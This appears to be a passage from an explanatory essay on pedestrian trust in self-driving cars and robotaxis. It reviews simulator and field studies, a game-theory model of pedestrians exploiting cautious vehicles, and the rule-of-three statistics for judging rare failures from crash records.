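### Stepping out in front of a car that does not stop

The first time the light in Leeds came on but the car didn't slow down, 35% of participants were on the road as the car went by. Most people had walked to the kerb and paused. Some set off as soon as the light came on and realised too late that the car wasn't slowing down. A few were more than a metre into the road, and the virtual car hit them.

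They had little time to correct the mistake. The light came on when the car was 38 metres away, or 2.8 seconds at 48 km/h. Crossing the 4.2-metre lane takes 3.2 seconds at 1.3 metres a second, so someone who started walking as soon as the light came on would have had to hurry to reach the other side before the car arrived.

The early-light group and the other group stepped out about equally often at the first failure. The researchers had expected the early light to be more dangerous, because people used to it had learned that the car would still be at full speed when the light came on, so a car that kept its speed for another second would look normal to them. At the second failure, nobody in the early-light group was on the road, compared with five of 25 people in the other group, a count inferred from the reported p-value of .019. Kaleefathullah and colleagues speculate that the early light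 had left people enough time to learn to wait and check the car's speed. Consistent with this, the early-light group entered the road later after the first failure than before it, even when the light was working properly.

The 35% figure excludes seven of the 60 participants because they had often been on the road when a car without a light drove through. The researchers' decision is reasonable if those people weren't taking the simulation seriously. But one of them told Kaleefathullah that he expected the simulated cars to stop for him because he always expects self-driving cars to stop for him in real life. The analysis therefore omits a clear case of overtrust.

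Nobody in Holländer and colleagues' experiment stepped out wrongly, which is a little lucky but consistent with the Leeds result. When their display failed, some people saw the green figure on a car that drove on, and others saw the yellow hand on a car that stopped. The versions alternated, so at most five people saw the first, dangerous version. If each of the five had a 35% chance of stepping out, the chance that none would is 0.65⁵, or about 12%.

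Neither experiment shows that repetition caused the mistakes. Kaleefathullah and colleagues conclude that pedestrians misuse a display "after repeated exposure", but they had no group for whom the light failed at the first encounter. Participants knew from the start what the light meant and rated it easy to understand from the first trials. A third of them might have stepped out even if the light had failed the first time they saw it. Researchers could test this by varying how many times the light works before it fails.

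### Why people might stop checking

There are still good reasons to expect experience to make people less careful. Holländer and colleagues cite an account by Wagner and others in which people overtrust a system by underestimating either how likely it is to fail or how bad the consequences would be. Watching cars stop can directly lower only people's estimate of how likely a failure is. But someone who comes to think failure is practically impossible has little reason to consider what it would do to her.

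If a robotaxi fails to yield once in 10,000 encounters, a pedestrian who crosses in front of one twice a day will see a failure about once every 14 years. In the meantime, every time she checks the car's speed, the check proves unnecessary. Checking takes only a second or so, but she sees no benefit from it. A car that failed once in ten encounters would keep her far more alert.

A few failures may not restore the habit either. Itoh and others, whom Holländer and colleagues also cite, found that trust in automation recovers quickly after a single malfunction and that people appear to become less sensitive to malfunctions as they experience more of them. In the virtual street, seven of the nine people who saw the display fail hesitated when it happened, so most had noticed something. But only two of the nine said afterwards that the car had not behaved as they expected. The others may have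 forgotten the failure, excused it or answered carelessly.

A display can mislead people even when it is working properly. *Should automated vehicles communicate their state or intent?* reports a laboratory study with videos of a car that could signal either "I am braking" or "I intend to yield to you". Both messages helped when the car yielded, and their absence helped people notice when it would not. The braking message had more potential to mislead, because a car can brake for reasons unrelated to the person watching. Kaleefathullah and colleagues describe a similar case where the car lights up for another pedestrian further along the road. To the nearer pedestrian, this looks just like a failure.

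The same paper recommends teaching people what displays do and don't guarantee. That might help, but the Leeds participants had just read an explanation of the light, which may be partly why they trusted the light.

### Cars that everyone knows will stop

Overtrust means relying on a car to stop when it won't, but trust could also cause problems when it is accurate. In 2018, Millard-Ball argued that self-driving cars will be so cautious and law-abiding that pedestrians will feel less vulnerable around them and take more risks. A pedestrian who can be sure that every robotaxi will brake for her never has to wait for one, so a robotaxi on a busy street may hardly move.

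Şahin, Hemesath and Boll (2022), in *Deviant Behavior of Pedestrians*, set the argument out as a game between pedestrian and car. Getting to go first is worth 1 to the pedestrian, and having to wait is worth −1. If both go, there is a crash, which costs her *C*. If the car stops with probability *p*, then

value of walking = *p* × 1 − (1 − *p*) × *C*

value of waiting = −1

Walking is better when *p* is greater than (*C* − 1) ÷ (*C* + 1). Şahin and colleagues give a threshold of 99.8%, which corresponds to a *C* of about 1,000. A car that stops 99% of the time is far too unreliable to exploit, because walking is then worth about −9. If the car is certain to stop, walking is worth 1 and waiting is never sensible.

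The game shows how much the argument depends on near-certainty. It also leaves out a good deal, as its authors point out, such as the fine, lecture or disapproving look that pedestrians may get for stepping into traffic. An extended version subtracts the expected penalty (its size multiplied by its probability) from the value of walking. It also adds any benefit of waiting itself, such as the satisfaction of behaving decently, to the value of waiting.

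The older idea of risk compensation leads to a similar prediction. Peltzman argued in 1975 that people respond to safety measures by taking more risks, which offsets some of the benefit. Wilde went further and proposed that everyone has a preferred level of risk and adjusts their behaviour to stay near it. On that view, a pedestrian who feels safer around robotaxis would offset the extra safety by stepping out later or looking at her phone. Researchers still dispute both theories, especially Wilde's.

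Şahin and colleagues tested the exploitation argument with 36 people who delivered pizzas on foot in virtual reality and earned a little money for crossing. They could jaywalk through a gap in the traffic or wait for a safe moment, and the vehicle behind the gap was either automated or driven by a human. People jaywalked more often in front of the automated vehicle, largely because the risk of a crash was lower and not because of automation as such, as the game predicts. Traffic rules and their enforcement reduced jaywalking in front of both kinds of vehicle.

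Colley and colleagues also tested this idea with the virtual street where an endless stream of cars braked only after someone stepped out. They designed it because game theory suggested that pedestrians would always cross in front of AVs without hesitation. Participants got quicker, but even in the third run they waited before stepping out. Three successful crossings were far too few to make them certain that a car would stop.

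A mistake couldn't hurt anyone in either experiment, so the game's *C* was close to zero for every participant, whatever the instructions said. A low *C* makes stepping out attractive even in front of an unreliable car, so virtual reality probably exaggerates how readily people would exploit robotaxis.

### Shuttle pods in Greenwich

*Pedestrians' perceived vulnerability and observed behaviours relating to crossing and passing interactions* (Hulse, 2022) looked at the question in a real street. In 2018, four self-driving pods carried passengers in Greenwich, London, along a path shared with pedestrians and cyclists. The pods travelled at about 9 mph (15 km/h), and people outside could not clearly see the steward on board. Before the trial, Hulse surveyed 267 people who lived or worked in the borough. During the trial, two researchers discreetly recorded what 330 passers-by did when they met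 a pod.

The survey found no sign that people feel less vulnerable around AVs, which is the first step in Millard-Ball's argument. Respondents rated a pedestrian's risk of becoming a casualty about the same around AVs as around ordinary vehicles (p = .54). They thought passengers would be in more danger in an AV than in an ordinary car.

The observations are harder to interpret. Sixty-six pedestrians reached an unmarked crossing point as a pod approached:

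| | Greenwich pods | Earlier studies of human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Did not wait for the vehicle to pass | 89% | 60–65% |
| Hesitated after stepping out | 15% | 41% stopped, 11% stepped back |
| Inattentive | 17% | 42% |

Forty-eight per cent crossed in front of the pod, and 41% set off and then walked round behind it. More than half of those who crossed in front did so when the pod was within 10 metres, a distance it covers in 2.4 seconds. About a fifth of them sped up while crossing, which suggests they became less comfortable as the pod got closer.

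People were much more deferential when a pod came along their path. Of those it met head-on, 95% moved aside, as did 73% of those it approached from behind. By contrast, pedestrians in a station car park in Leeds got priority over human drivers 65% of the time. The only person in Greenwich who clearly exploited a pod was a young man who deliberately walked in front of it and made it crawl behind him before letting it through with a rude gesture.

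Hulse concludes that the prediction was not borne out. That is fair for the survey and for people who met the pods along the path, but the crossing figures give the prediction some support. With 59 of 66 people not waiting, the true share is probably between 80% and 95%, well above the earlier figures for human drivers. But the difference may have nothing to do with automation. A small vehicle at 9 mph is less frightening than a car at 30 mph, and the earlier studies took place on other roads and in other countries. Isolating the effect of automation would have required a pod of the same size and speed with a visible driver, which the study didn't have.

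A more basic reason Greenwich can't settle the matter is that the argument is about vehicles people know will yield, and these pods were new. The survey respondents had not encountered them, and the people on the path had at most a few weeks to get used to them. Hulse acknowledges that pedestrians might become bolder as they learn from their own encounters and from watching other people's.

Observations elsewhere of whether people exploit self-driving vehicles are mixed too. Hulse describes video by Madigan and others of self-driving shuttles in France and Greece, which gave no evidence that people would stop or change course to give way. In a small German study by Löcken and others, people sometimes refused to move for a vehicle behind them and sometimes stepped onto the grass to avoid it. Nordhoff and colleagues interviewed US residents in places where people meet driverless cars every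 week, and about a third mentioned letting the cars go first.

Trust seems to make people more willing to cross. Ye and colleagues summarise a video survey by Feng and others (2024) of 589 people in China, in which people who trusted AVs more were more willing to cross in front of them. But robotaxis and pedestrians need this willingness to share the road smoothly, since people have to be ready to cross when a car yields. Crossing becomes exploitation only when people step out to force a car to stop, and a survey about willingness to cross does not distinguish between the two.

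### What twenty safe crossings can establish

A pedestrian who has crossed in front of robotaxis twenty times without trouble may feel that she knows what they will do. Some simple arithmetic shows how little she has learned about rare failures. If a car fails in a share *f* of encounters, and encounters are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* of them is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. The largest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one that makes this chance 5%:

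(1 − *f*)ⁿ = 0.05

For small *f*, the solution is very close to 3 ÷ *n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Encounters without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 15% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,500 | 0.2% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

Twenty good crossings can't rule out a car that fails one time in eight. (The exact upper bound on the failure rate is 13.9%.) They do rule out a car that usually fails, so someone who expected that can reasonably trust the cars more afterwards. But twenty good crossings don't justify moving from "it will probably stop" to "it always stops".

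Stepping out was worthwhile in the game only if the car failed to stop in fewer than 0.2% of encounters. To be confident of that from her own experience, a pedestrian would need about 1,500 encounters without a failure (third row of the table), which would take about two years at two encounters a day. If people start exploiting robotaxis after a month, they will be relying on what they have heard about the cars or taking a gamble.

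Real encounters are also less informative than the formula assumes, because they aren't independent. Twenty crossings on one dry afternoon at one zebra crossing, like those in Guangzhou, are nearly the same test repeated twenty times. They can't show how the car handles heavy rain or a child who runs out from behind a van.

A company's whole fleet has enough encounters to reveal rare failures. Waymo alone completed about 1.5 million driverless rides in California in September 2026. If only one ride in ten involved giving way to a pedestrian, that would be 150,000 encounters in a month. A month without a failure would then put the upper bound on the failure rate at one in 50,000. Pedestrians can't observe that record themselves, so how well founded their trust is depends on the figures that companies and regulators publish.

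Crash figures mean little without the miles driven and a benchmark for human drivers on similar streets. Suppose, with invented numbers, that human drivers injure a pedestrian once every 2 million miles. At that rate, a fleet that has driven 5 million miles would be expected to injure 2.5 people. Even if it had injured nobody, by the rule of three the 95% upper limit on its rate would be 3 ÷ 2.5, or 1.2 times the human rate, so the fleet might still be slightly worse. After 50 million miles, the expected number is 25. If the fleet had injured five people, its rate would be a fifth of the human rate, with a 95% confidence interval from about 6% to 47%, which would be good evidence that the cars are safer.

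Deaths are much rarer than injuries, so a fleet's death rate takes far longer to assess. If human drivers killed one pedestrian every 100 million miles, a fleet would have to drive 300 million miles without killing one before anyone could say with 95% confidence that its rate was no higher.

A good crash record partly reflects how pedestrians behave. When people are wary and many let the cars pass, the cars rarely have to brake for someone who steps out at the last moment. If the good record makes people bolder, the cars will face harder situations than the record covers. Trust that was well calibrated one year could then be too high the next, even with the same software.

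### When a failure becomes news

Most pedestrians will never see a robotaxi fail, so they learn about failures from the news. The best-known case is still the first pedestrian death involving a self-driving car, in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, when an Uber test car hit a woman crossing the road. The car had a safety driver, and Holländer and colleagues note that the driver's overreliance on the automation is suspected of having played a major part.

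In Pittsburgh, where Uber was also testing, many people told BikePGH in 2019 that the death had worsened their opinion, yet approval of the testing had hardly changed. Opinion may have dropped after the crash and recovered within the year, much as trust did in the Leeds simulator. Or people who already disliked the cars may have been the most likely to say that the crash had worsened their opinion. The two surveys were two years apart and questioned different people, so we can't tell from them which explanation is right.

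San Francisco's polls have a similar gap. They show support rising after 2023, but GrowSF's figures don't cover the period before the incidents that it thinks made people sceptical, so the earlier fall in support is an inference.

News of a crash is harder to judge than a bad encounter because it seldom includes how many times such cars have stopped. Participants in Leeds who saw the light fail could weigh that against the 18 times it had worked. A newspaper reader can't tell whether a crash was one failure in a thousand encounters or one in ten million. Her trust may fall too far after a crash, just as it can rise too far after twenty good crossings, because in both cases she doesn't know how often the cars fail.
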